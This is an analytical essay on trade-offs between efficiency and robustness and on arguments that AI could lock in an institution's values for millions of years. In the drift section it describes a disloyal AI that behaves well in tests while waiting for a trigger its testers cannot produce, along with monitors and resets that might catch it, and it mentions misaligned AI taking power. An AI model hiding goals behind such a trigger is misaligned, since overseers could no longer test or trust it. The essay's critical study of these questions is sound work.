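At the best division, moving a little protection from one threat to the other brings no gain. This happens when 0.9/r₁² equals 0.1/r₂², so the flood gets 0.75 of the protection and the fire gets 0.25. The expected loss is then 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. An even split would give 2.0, so tuning cuts the loss by a fifth.

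If the climate dries and the two probabilities swap, the tuned town's expected loss rises to 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25, or 3.73, while the expected loss with an even split stays at 2.0. The planners have some room for error, because the tuned division does better than the even split as long as the chance of a flood is above 75%. But even if the probabilities never change, the tuned town loses 4 in a fire, twice as much as a town with evenly split protection.

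Carlson and Doyle's best-known example is a forester who wants the largest possible harvest from land where a spark may fall. Firebreaks limit the damage but take up space that could grow trees. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of this problem exactly. The forester should put many firebreaks where sparks are likely and few where they are rare, so a spark in a low-risk area burns a very large patch. Fire sizes then follow a power law, which makes very large fires far more common than a bell curve would. In a two-dimensional forest, raising the size threshold tenfold makes fires above it about 32 times rarer. In real forests it makes them only about 3 times rarer, so the model illustrates the mechanism but doesn't explain real forest fires.

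Newman and colleagues then made the forester averse to risk, by giving large fires more weight than their share of the lost trees. In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average harvest fell from 0.904 of the maximum to 0.900 with moderate aversion and 0.888 with strong aversion, a loss of less than 2% even in the stronger case. Large fires became much rarer, and the forester could no longer lose everything. They only conjectured that the cautious forest would also do better if sparks began to fall in new places, and they warned that caution could reduce the harvest more in other models.

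*Complexity and robustness* (2002) makes a stronger claim, that highly structured design is "inevitably intertwined" with behaviour that is robust yet fragile. The forester's case supports this only weakly, because the cautious forest still has carefully placed firebreaks but much less of the danger. Network mathematics gives better evidence of a conflict between robustness and performance. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studied networks with linear dynamics, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and found that a large network can be robust to changes in its connections or good at tasks such as carrying information over long distances, but not both. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) looked for fragile points in three mathematical models of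 how cells divide. Drugs in cancer trials target the fragile mechanisms it identified, which is some evidence that these points matter in living cells too.

### Open-ended AI

A system that never stopped exploring would avoid March's trap, and some AI researchers want to build one. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define open-ended AI as a system that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Both conditions concern L, the penalty for predicting an output badly:

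novel: for all t < t′, some t* > t′ has E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)]

learnable: for all t < t′ < t*, E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)] > E[L(Mₜ′, Aₜ*)]

Here Mₜ is what the observer knows at time t, and Aₜ is the system's output at that time. Suppose an observer watches the system until Monday and then stops learning. Novelty means that for any later day, some output after it will be even harder for this observer to predict than that day's output. Learnability means that an observer who watched until Friday would predict later outputs better than one who stopped on Monday. The learnability requirement excludes television static, which stays unpredictable however long anyone watches.

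A safety check on an open-ended system loses value with time, because an inspector who judges this week's output correctly may still know little about next year's. Supporters of predictable AI would keep a system within conditions where they can forecast its failures, but an open-ended system is designed to leave those conditions. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety, novelty and speed (the rate at which new outputs appear) cannot all be maximised, and that improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that takes actions for its user). It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its public library of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library.

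This is weak evidence. Fast growth and poor security occurred together, but a rushed product with nothing novel in it could have both, and there was no slower release of OpenClaw for comparison. The definition doesn't imply the trade-off either, because it concerns prediction and includes no measure of harm. For example, a program could compose increasingly novel melodies at any speed without harming anyone.

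A limit on checking would explain the trade-off better. Suppose reviewers can examine 100 outputs a day and a system produces 1,000. They can slow the system down, let 900 outputs through unchecked, or make the outputs so alike that one check covers ten. These choices give up speed, safety and novelty respectively. But the limit depends on how much time and effort each check takes. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that needed about a million attempts to discover a new rule for packing items into bins. A computer could run and score each attempt automatically, so speed and novelty did not make the search unsafe. Packing rules are easier to test than new drugs, though, because they have a clear score and a bad one does no harm in a test.

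The trade-off between safety, speed and novelty may be less fixed than Sheth and colleagues claim. They recommend automatic monitors that pass only doubtful cases to more capable supervisors, and open-ended systems that search for faults in other AI systems. If these proposals work, developers could make a system safer without making it slower or its output less novel. The trade-off would return once the system produced things the monitors could not judge.

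### When the trade-off binds

Computer scientists disagree more about how often the conflict between optimisation and adaptability matters than about whether it exists. Vardi (2021), in *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*, complains that his field teaches students to judge an algorithm by the time and memory it uses, and neglects what happens when something goes wrong. He defines efficiency as optimal adaptation to an existing environment, and resilience as the ability to adapt to large or sudden changes in it. On these definitions, the two conflict only if what suits today's environment doesn't suit tomorrow's. One of his examples is sexual reproduction, which finds good solutions less efficiently than other search methods but makes a species more adaptable, because it favours genes that work well with many others.

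Vardi also argues that markets provide too little resilience, just as drivers would buy too little insurance if the law didn't make them. *Balancing efficiency and resilience objectives in pursuit of sustainable infrastructure transformations* (Markolf, Helmrich and colleagues, 2022) similarly suggests treating the resilience of infrastructure as a public good. It is sensible to measure efficiency over a period long enough to include the cost of breakdowns, and the resilient system may then be the efficient one. But somebody still has to pay for the spare capacity now and guess how often breakdowns will come.

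A wasteful system can often gain on both measures. Economists call the best achievable combinations the "frontier", where more of one thing means less of another. Most systems are some way inside it. Made of Bugs gives the example of fixing a foolish performance bug, which makes a program faster and leaves more room for a surge in traffic. Suppose the post office has two clerks with separate queues, each at 80% utilisation, so a visit lasts 5 service times. If the customers form one queue for both clerks, the formula becomes 1/(1 − utilisation²) and a visit lasts only 2.8. The manager could even let utilisation rise to 85%. A visit would then last 3.6 service times, or 4.6 if the number of customers rose by 4%. After the same rise, a visit with separate queues that started at 80% would last about 6.

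The merged queue at 85% is therefore more efficient and copes better with a small surge, but worse with a large one. If the number of customers rose by 20%, the clerks with separate queues would be at 96% of capacity and waits would be very long. The clerks with the merged queue would be at 102%, and the queue would keep growing. Anyone who claims a gain in resilience therefore has to specify the size of the shock.

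Designers can also optimise for adaptability directly. If the town's planners think there is a one-in-five chance that the probabilities of flood and fire will swap, their best division is about 0.63 and 0.37. Like the cautious forester, they accept a slightly higher expected loss if nothing changes (1.70 instead of 1.60) in return for a much lower one if the swap happens (2.58 instead of 3.73).

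This works only for dangers that the planners have listed. If an earthquake comes and they have set aside nothing for it, the formula gives an unlimited loss, and the even split between flood and fire does no better than the tuned one. The town can instead spend its whole unit on a mobile reserve, a crew that can go to any emergency. If the crew is as effective as purpose-built defences, the loss is 1 every time, which is lower than the tuned town's expected loss even in the conditions the planners expected. If it is only 60% as effective, the loss is always 1.67, slightly worse than the tuned town's 1.6 but far better if the probabilities swap. Above 62.5%, the town can prepare for other conditions without accepting a higher expected loss in the usual ones.

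Engineers have to trade efficiency against adaptability when they have already removed the obvious waste and flexible resources cost much more than specialised ones. Even then, the loss of adaptability may not matter. A factory that was certain to make the same jar for fifty years, with steady orders and reliable machines, would be right to run with very little slack. The trade-off is hardest to manage in a mature, heavily optimised system whose surroundings start to change, because its owners have no easy savings left to pay for flexibility, and years of good results give them little reason to think they need it.

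## The argument that advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years

To last a million years, an institution would have to survive far more change than any factory faces, and keep its purpose throughout. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make this possible, because an institution run by AI could keep changing its methods without changing its goals. Holling's warm-blooded animals similarly hold their internal temperature steady while varying almost everything else.

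"AGI and Lock-in" argues that an AGI-based institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. This is a claim about feasibility, and the paper says much less about whether anyone would do it. It assumes AI of roughly human ability and allows that making the AI stable enough might take further work after AGI arrives.

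The founders would have to record their values in detail, build AI that follows them, stop the institution's goals from drifting, and stop anything from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about recording values and preventing overthrow solid, but are less certain about building the AI and preventing drift.

### Preserving the values

Founders have usually had to put their wishes in writing, and a text doesn't cover questions its writers never considered. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. With AGI, founders could preserve their judgment as well as their words. They could discuss difficult cases with an AI system at great length, until it could predict their views on cases they had never discussed. If scientists learned to reproduce a person's brain in a computer (whole-brain emulation),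 the institution could consult the founders' own minds. The institution's values could be as specific as reverence for one religion or as open as a rule that all major decisions must be democratic. A few sets of values couldn't be preserved this way, such as those that forbid fixing any values in place.

An AI system consists of a very long string of digits, and faulty hardware occasionally changes one. Engineers deal with this by digital error correction. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of each digit, compares them regularly and replaces any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong at each comparison, and errors in different copies are independent. A majority of three is wrong when two or three copies are wrong, which has a probability of

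3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. A majority of five is wrong only about 0.001% of the time. Each further pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of nearly 30, and more sophisticated codes need much less duplication.

The same method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next one. If the calculation has w operations, the hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows in proportion to log(w), and the total number of operations, counting the repeats, grows in proportion to w log(w). Going from a million operations to a trillion therefore only doubles the number of machines needed at each step.

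### What a million years requires

If an institution has the same risk p of failing every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an even chance of lasting a million years,

(1 − p)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.693 / 1,000,000

or about 7 in 10 million. A yearly risk of 1% gives an even chance of lasting only 69 years, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 gives about 690.

Digital storage can preserve information for a million years without error if a computer keeps enough copies and compares them once a year. With five copies, a digit will go wrong about ten times in that period. With seven copies, it has a 71% chance of surviving intact, and with nine, a 99% chance. Even a mind made of a trillion digits would need fewer than 30 copies to be almost sure of lasting without an error.

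These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If something has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of destroying every copy at once, the institution has an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years, no matter how many copies it keeps. The paper acknowledges this, giving the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys everything stored in it. It proposes spreading copies across the Earth and replacing any that a local disaster destroys, which leaves only worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks. But spreading copies out doesn't protect against a design fault that every copy has had from the start.

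### Building AI that follows them

A perfect record of the founders' values is useless if the AI systems in charge don't act on it. Researchers have not solved the alignment problem, which is the task of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think founders would face an easier version of this problem, because the founders could use AI that is no more capable than a person. They could also use slow and expensive methods to check it, because a dominant institution could ban any rival AI that was cheaper or faster.

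The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly either. People who would otherwise have to pass power down through the generations may prefer one imperfect handover to an endless series of them. If an institution's purpose is to ban weapons of mass destruction, the AI can judge some borderline cases differently from the founders as long as it stops every clear violation.

AI could eventually be easier to trust than human officials, who always have some private ambitions. Supervisors could test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its intentions from its internal workings. The paper argues that the easier problem is probably solvable with enough time and investment. It also argues that if developers deploy AGI widely before solving it, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. The paper doesn't discuss whether that rule would be stable.

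### Preventing drift

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but a program that runs correctly may still learn something that changes its goals. An AI system that governs has to keep learning about the world. If its goals were completely separate from the rest of its thinking, learning would not change them. But people's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AI system's values may be too. Goals also depend on concepts whose meanings can shift. An AI system told to protect all citizens might have to decide whether a digital copy of a citizen counts as one.

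The main remedy is to reset the AI. When the institution faced an unfamiliar or important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would have had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. Because the way a question is put can affect the answer, the institution could start several copies, brief each one differently and have them discuss the decision. It could also reset AI systems in routine jobs often. Systems in jobs that need long experience couldn't be reset as often, so supervisors with less exposure would watch them. The supervisors couldn't judge every choice, but they could block a catastrophic one.

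Majority votes would remove drift that was effectively random, just as they correct random errors in storage. They would not help if the same experience changed every voter. If there is a 1% chance that some new fact would corrupt every copy that understood it, a vote among a thousand copies is no safer than a single copy. Resets have a similar weakness, because a fresh copy may need that fact to make its decision.

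The institution would therefore have to detect copies that had drifted, as well as outvote them. Warning signs would include a well-informed copy making choices that a less-informed one strongly opposed, or thoughts that showed doubt about the founding principles. A disloyal system might behave well in every test while waiting for a signal that its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. Supervisors could take over whenever a system received such a signal, or examine its internal workings for signs of such a plan. Testing is most reliable when the testers are at least as capable as the system, which is easiest to arrange if the institution never improves its AI.

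Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

Saying that these methods are "more likely than not" to work is consistent with the institution's yearly risk limit of 7 in 10 million, because doubt about whether the methods work at all applies once and does not build up every year. If there is a 60% chance that they work almost perfectly and a 40% chance that they fail within a few centuries, the institution has a nearly 60% chance of lasting a million years.

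### Preventing disruption

Governments have usually lost power through invasion, the death of leaders, rebellion, or new technologies that favoured people with different values. "AGI and Lock-In" argues that none of these would threaten an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution would have no foreign rivals, and its AI systems wouldn't age or mutiny. It could also build as many loyal AI systems as it needed, so no new invention would give a small group of opponents enough of an advantage to overpower it.

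Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or 1 in a million per year. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk from all causes together can be no more than about 7 in 10 million, so this risk alone is too high. If the natural risk stayed constant, human civilisation would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for that long. A civilisation of machines should do better. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger people all over the world mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy, and biological diseases wouldn't affect them.

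The institution would also have to stop people from attacking it. In the most extreme case, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power that probably equals or exceeds that of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people 24 hours a day would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Two decades at the slowest rate would bring the cost down to about $19 trillion a year, and one decade at the fastest to about $2 trillion. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that AGI will speed up this fall and make the world much richer.

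So much surveillance may be unnecessary. The paper suggests it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving to found an independent civilisation in space. People could otherwise live as they liked, and could even vote to change the institution if its founders had allowed it. The paper's main doubt is about computer security, since a world that relied on one centralised system might be vulnerable to a single devastating hack that a more divided world would survive.

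Alien civilisations are the main exception, because they might be at least as powerful as the institution when the two first met. The argument relies on models that put such a meeting billions of years away, so it is unlikely to matter in the first few million years.

These arguments are strong once the institution is dominant, but they depend on it having already won or received more power than any government has ever had. The paper claims only that a large enough part of the world could create such an institution if it wanted to.

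### Stability through stagnation

An institution can also prevent drift by reducing how much its AI has to learn. It could keep its AI systems away from unsettling arguments and accept worse decisions on questions that can't be settled without those arguments. It could also halt all philosophy that might change its values, or even halt all technological and social progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth because it "would be compatible with complete stagnation".

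Some founders might be able to preserve unusual values only by forbidding their institutions from asking certain philosophical questions. Careful moral thought may lead everyone to similar conclusions, whatever they believed at the start. If so, institutions that kept asking these questions would come to agree. The authors think this convergence is possible, and acknowledge that their claim about preserving many different values would then apply only to institutions that refused to ask the questions.

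By halting progress completely, the institution would give up economic growth and any discovery that might have served its goals better. It would also have to stop everyone else from making progress. If it relied on an old kind of AI because it trusted that AI's goals, anyone who built a better kind would be a threat, so the halt might require more surveillance than the institution otherwise needed. If the founders had made a factual or moral mistake, the ban on new ideas could prevent their successors from finding it.

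Halting technological progress before it could settle other planets would also confine the institution to Earth. The sun will probably kill all complex life there in one to two billion years and destroy the planet in seven to eight billion, so the institution would end by then at the latest. This limit hardly affects the claim about millions of years, but it rules out lasting for trillions. The institution would lose less if it delayed the halt until it had spacecraft and a defence against asteroids, but it would have to keep its values steady through a longer period of change.

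Like the jar factory, a halted institution would be ready only for conditions that somebody had prepared for. But a dominant institution could prevent most of the changes that people cause, while the factory's owners can't stop customers from wanting a new jar. The institution would still have to deal with natural changes using the technology it had when it stopped. That technology may be enough for a few million years on Earth, because the known natural dangers are rare and fairly well understood. The authors are less sure that anyone knows what the dangers are over a trillion years. Aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long. They say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible, which is not a forecast that such a society will exist.

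### Why someone might try

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses only briefly whether people would build such an institution. Some dictators have wanted to control the distant future, and many other people would like to make certain disasters permanently impossible. Rivals who don't trust each other could jointly build AI to enforce a compromise. People might also want stability for their own safety. AI could think much faster than humans, so it might cause as much upheaval in a year as people now see in decades. Leaders who wanted only to survive that period would still have to do much of what a lasting order requires, and extending it might then take little extra effort.

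The paper also gives a statistical reason to expect lock-in. If society has some fixed chance every year of entering a state that it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, this becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. But the argument assumes that permanent states are possible, so anyone who doubts that has no reason to accept it.

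### MacAskill on control and disruption

MacAskill goes further and argues that lasting effects are fairly likely to begin within the lifetimes of people now alive. *Persistent Path-Dependence* responds to the view that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing people do now will make a predictable difference to the far future. History could still settle after constant change, as a roulette ball does. But the ball settles because friction slows it down, so MacAskill has to show what would slow historical change.

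Some of his mechanisms would give people more control over the future. One is the AI-run institution, but his case for it relies on the argument by Finnveden and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence. Another is very long life. If Stalin could have copied his mind into computers, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their own children. A dictator would not need to watch subjects who had been designed to admire him, and a democracy could preserve its current morals by designing every new generation to share them. Finally, people might learn to edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt.

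Long life may matter less than the Stalin example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. But this finding is weak evidence about a ruler who could also replace his officials and soldiers with copies of himself.

Other mechanisms would make disruption rarer. Upheavals caused by new inventions would end if people had already discovered nearly everything. A single world power would have no foreign competitors. Even without one, borders could stop moving if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks defenders of star systems would, more likely than not, have this advantage. An attacker would have to cross light years in view of the defenders, who could surround their system with dust. A spacecraft travelling near light speed would explode on hitting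 it. Whoever settled a star first could then keep it indefinitely. He adds that some things could still change, since ideas could spread between star systems without any change of ownership.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders wouldn't need a permanent system at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their lives faster than they aged.

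A government whose terms keep getting longer will still almost certainly lose power eventually, unless its risk of losing power in each term falls fast enough. Suppose its first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the risk stays at 10% per term. After 17 terms, or about 1.3 million years, it has only a 17% chance of still being in power, and this chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

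MacAskill gives the general rule in a footnote. If h(s) is the risk of failure per year at time s, the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral adds up the risk from every moment so far. If this total stays finite however long one waits, the institution has some chance of lasting forever. This requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/t. When each term is twice as long as the last but carries the same 10% risk, the yearly risk falls roughly as 1/t, which is just too slow.

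The rule also shows how hard this would be to achieve, because any risk that the leaders cannot reduce sets a floor on the government's yearly risk of collapse. With a floor of only 1 in a million, the government would have at best an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. It could still shape the future for a very long time, but only if its security initially grew fast enough to stay ahead of dangers that nobody had yet discovered.

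### How likely is a lasting order?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He presents the figure as his own view and shows no calculation.

The estimated one-third fall in expected variance does not necessarily mean a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal probability. The expected variance would fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and otherwise changed nothing. It would also fall by a third if events shifted the odds, in one direction or the other, from 50–50 to about 79–21. In the second case, nothing would be settled, and later generations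 would still have a great deal to decide.

He thinks this could happen so soon largely because of AI. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years. Someone who expected slower progress could accept all the mechanisms he describes and still think this century much less decisive.

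The economist Bryan Caplan, in a book chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, this is about 0.5% per century. His estimate is narrower than MacAskill's, which would also count a liberal order that lasted just as long. It also requires much less durability than the claims about millions of years. A government has an even chance of lasting a thousand years if its yearly risk of falling is about 7 in 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, that risk would have to be a thousand times lower.

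Caplan admitted that his figure involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that he based it on how earlier totalitarian regimes had weakened or ended. Foreign armies defeated some. In others, new leaders relaxed control after a dictator's death, partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer countries to compare itself with, and new technology could help it watch its citizens and extend its leaders' lives. Caplan therefore feared that creating a world government to prevent some other catastrophe might cause a worse catastrophe.

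80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan's 5% but gives no number. It argues that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would still end eventually. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because 80,000 Hours describes Caplan's 5% as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", while his estimate was for totalitarianism lasting a thousand years.

People sometimes quote Toby Ord's risk estimates in this discussion. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put the total risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI. That total covers extinction as well as permanent dystopia, so it is weak evidence of how likely a lasting regime is. Ord also counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys humanity's chance of a good future, even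 if it doesn't last for millions of years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he offered the numbers only to show the right order of magnitude.

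## The argument that no order will stay fixed

Caplan feared a world government partly because it would have no rivals to bring it down. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shares some of that fear, but he doubts that AI would make anyone's values permanent. In 2022 he replied to the book *What We Owe the Future*, in which MacAskill argued that AI could keep a ruling ideology in place for as long as civilisation exists, because software can copy itself and doesn't age.

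### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates two ways in which values could stop changing. A power whose values never change could take over the world and impose them. Or, without a takeover, competition in a stable universe could gradually make the fittest values the most common. MacAskill's boldest claims are about a takeover, and Hanson thinks they rely too heavily on the fact that AI need not die.

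Living forever doesn't keep values steady. Firms, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it tends to deteriorate and its values often change. Hanson also doubts that an AI system could keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking.

Some of Hanson's comparisons are weaker than others. A nation's values change partly because its citizens die and their children think differently, which wouldn't happen to an AI that doesn't die. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that people's values shift with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such shifts helped their ancestors reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals might be able to build AI without these causes of change. But an AI that governs would have to keep learning, so Hanson's doubt about separate goals still applies.

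Even if one agent's values never changed, a civilisation's values still could. Suppose ten AI-run companies each keep their founders' aims for a thousand years. If two come to own nearly everything and the other eight go bankrupt, the values that govern the world have changed, even though no company changed its own. To prevent this, one agent would have to defeat all its rivals and stay ahead of any new ones.

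Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios, "foom", could produce such a victory. In it, a single AI improves itself so quickly that its abilities soon far exceed those of humanity combined. Hanson has long been sceptical of foom, and he complains that MacAskill mentions slower routes without showing how they would lead to lock-in.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offered two other routes a year later. Rivals could agree to create a dominant institution without any of them conquering the others. Values might also settle without a ruler if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer aged, and anyone could easily give an AI any goal. An AI built to fill the world with temples might then earn money and defend territory as well as one built to fill it with gardens. Eight of the ten companies could still fail through bad luck, but which ones failed would no longer depend on their values.

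Hanson also objects to the word "forever". He expects any civilisation from Earth to face competition in roughly a billion years from "grabby" aliens, which spread through space and take over what they find. This competition would end a monopoly on power, but the values behind it might survive if territory is easy to defend. His objection does not affect the claim about millions of years.

### Competition and cultural drift

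If nobody wins, competition may keep pushing the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

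Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between rivals or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that rivals then fail to coordinate, and a 50% chance that defenders then have no great advantage. If competition always decides the outcome when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility has to be very confident about at least one of the three.

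An evolutionary future could still stop changing, however. Rapid invention keeps altering which practices are most competitive, so few have time to spread everywhere. If invention stopped, the most competitive practices could take over and stay. Competition would then have produced lock-in without any ruler imposing it, which is a problem for the argument that competition will keep the future open.

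In *Our Big Oops*, a later post also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes another source of change, cultural drift. He treats culture as evolving by natural selection. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease removed those whose customs served them badly. Now a single worldwide elite sets many norms, and cultures rarely die. Technology still improves quickly because one firm can try a new method alone. Norms about status or family are harder to change alone, so they improve mainly when whole cultures compete. Hanson expects that without this competition, such norms will drift away from what keeps a society going.

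Hanson thinks falling birth rates are the most plausible sign of drift. If they continue, he expects the population and the economy to shrink and innovation to stop, until small religious groups with many children take over. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would number nearly 10 billion after three centuries. Its descendants would grow rich, form a new worldwide culture and start drifting again. But growth on that scale requires fifteen doublings in a row, with few children leaving the group or choosing smaller families. Hanson also lists rising mental illness and excessive regulation as possible signs of drift, but both could easily have other causes.

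AI might drift too. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* gives no reason to expect less internal drift among AI systems that inherit human habits, but it predicts stronger selection. If people could copy digital minds faster than the economy grew, wages would fall to subsistence and failing cultures would die out again. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that market competition among AI systems could end drift this way, unless people shield AI from markets or bind it by law to human culture. Founders who wanted lock-in would bind AI in this way. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, they could also weaken selection through error correction, which removes nearly all the copying mistakes that evolution needs to produce variation.

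Hanson doesn't think drift is unstoppable. In a more recent Overcoming Bias post, he favours steering culture deliberately instead of leaving it to accidental variation and selection. Anyone who could steer a culture away from decline could presumably also keep it from changing.

### What has brought governments down

No government has yet stayed fixed for close to a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* gives four reasons for this and argues that each could disappear.

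Foreign intervention is the most obvious reason orders end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. A world government would face no foreign powers, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that the lack of one so far is only weak evidence against one forming, because it hasn't been technically feasible for long. But founding one is an unsolved political problem. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson thinks existing forms of government become less competent at larger scales, and that a world government of one of these forms probably wouldn't last long.

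Leaders also die, and their successors may change course, as Mao's did when they began to open China to private business within a few years of his death. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), described a dilemma for totalitarian states with freer neighbours. If they shut their future leaders off from foreign influence, they fall dangerously behind, and if they don't, those leaders may lose faith in the system. AI officials that never died would need no successors, but they would keep the order fixed only if their goals stayed the same as they learned. In a Redwood Research scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write, an AI that does research needs long-term memory to study new topics for months, and the memory changes it. Sometimes it revises its values on purpose after thinking about moral philosophy, and sometimes it finds that its attitude to democracy has shifted and can't tell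 why. The scenario is fictional, but nobody has yet shown how to rule out such changes.

New technology can favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This would stop at technological maturity, but nobody knows when that would be, or whether a civilisation could recognise it. Until then, an institution would have to rely on its dominance, which again requires a united world and loyal AI.

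The last danger is revolt from within. In 1917 the Russian tsar sent soldiers to put down protests in Petrograd, and many joined the protesters instead. A government with automated police and soldiers would not depend on anyone's willingness to shoot. This is a strong reply to the danger of revolt if the machines are secure and obey the government's orders. If they aren't, one flaw could turn the whole force against the government at once, whereas human soldiers have to decide one by one or in small groups.

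The four replies therefore rest mainly on two unsolved problems: uniting the world's powers and building AI that keeps its goals. This makes them weaker in one way, since an alignment failure would undo several at once. But sceptics would be wrong to count four separate obstacles. If each problem independently has a 70% chance of being solved, the chance of solving both is 49%, while treating the replies as four independent 70% chances would give only 24%.

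### Brittleness against permanence

Any institution that lasts a million years will meet conditions its founders didn't foresee. If heavily optimised systems break in such conditions, an optimised order is unlikely to last. To last, it would need reserves and some ability to change how it works, and each change might also alter its values.

Hanson adds that large systems can decay without any outside shock. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that big computer programs grow harder to change as new features tie together parts that used to be separate, until the owners throw them away and start again. Legal systems also become tangled, although a reformer can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, while those with only a few innovate much less. Hanson leaves open whether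 a world government would behave like a competitive industry or an old program, and whether a simple, modular design would be enough to prevent its decay.

Some statistical evidence suggests that states age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. The data covered 324 states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). In that article, the archaeologist Tim Kohler describes droughts and other disasters as often mere triggers, whose effect depended on the society's internal condition. Growing complexity, inequality and environmental damage may explain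 the decline in resilience, but the study did not establish which mattered.

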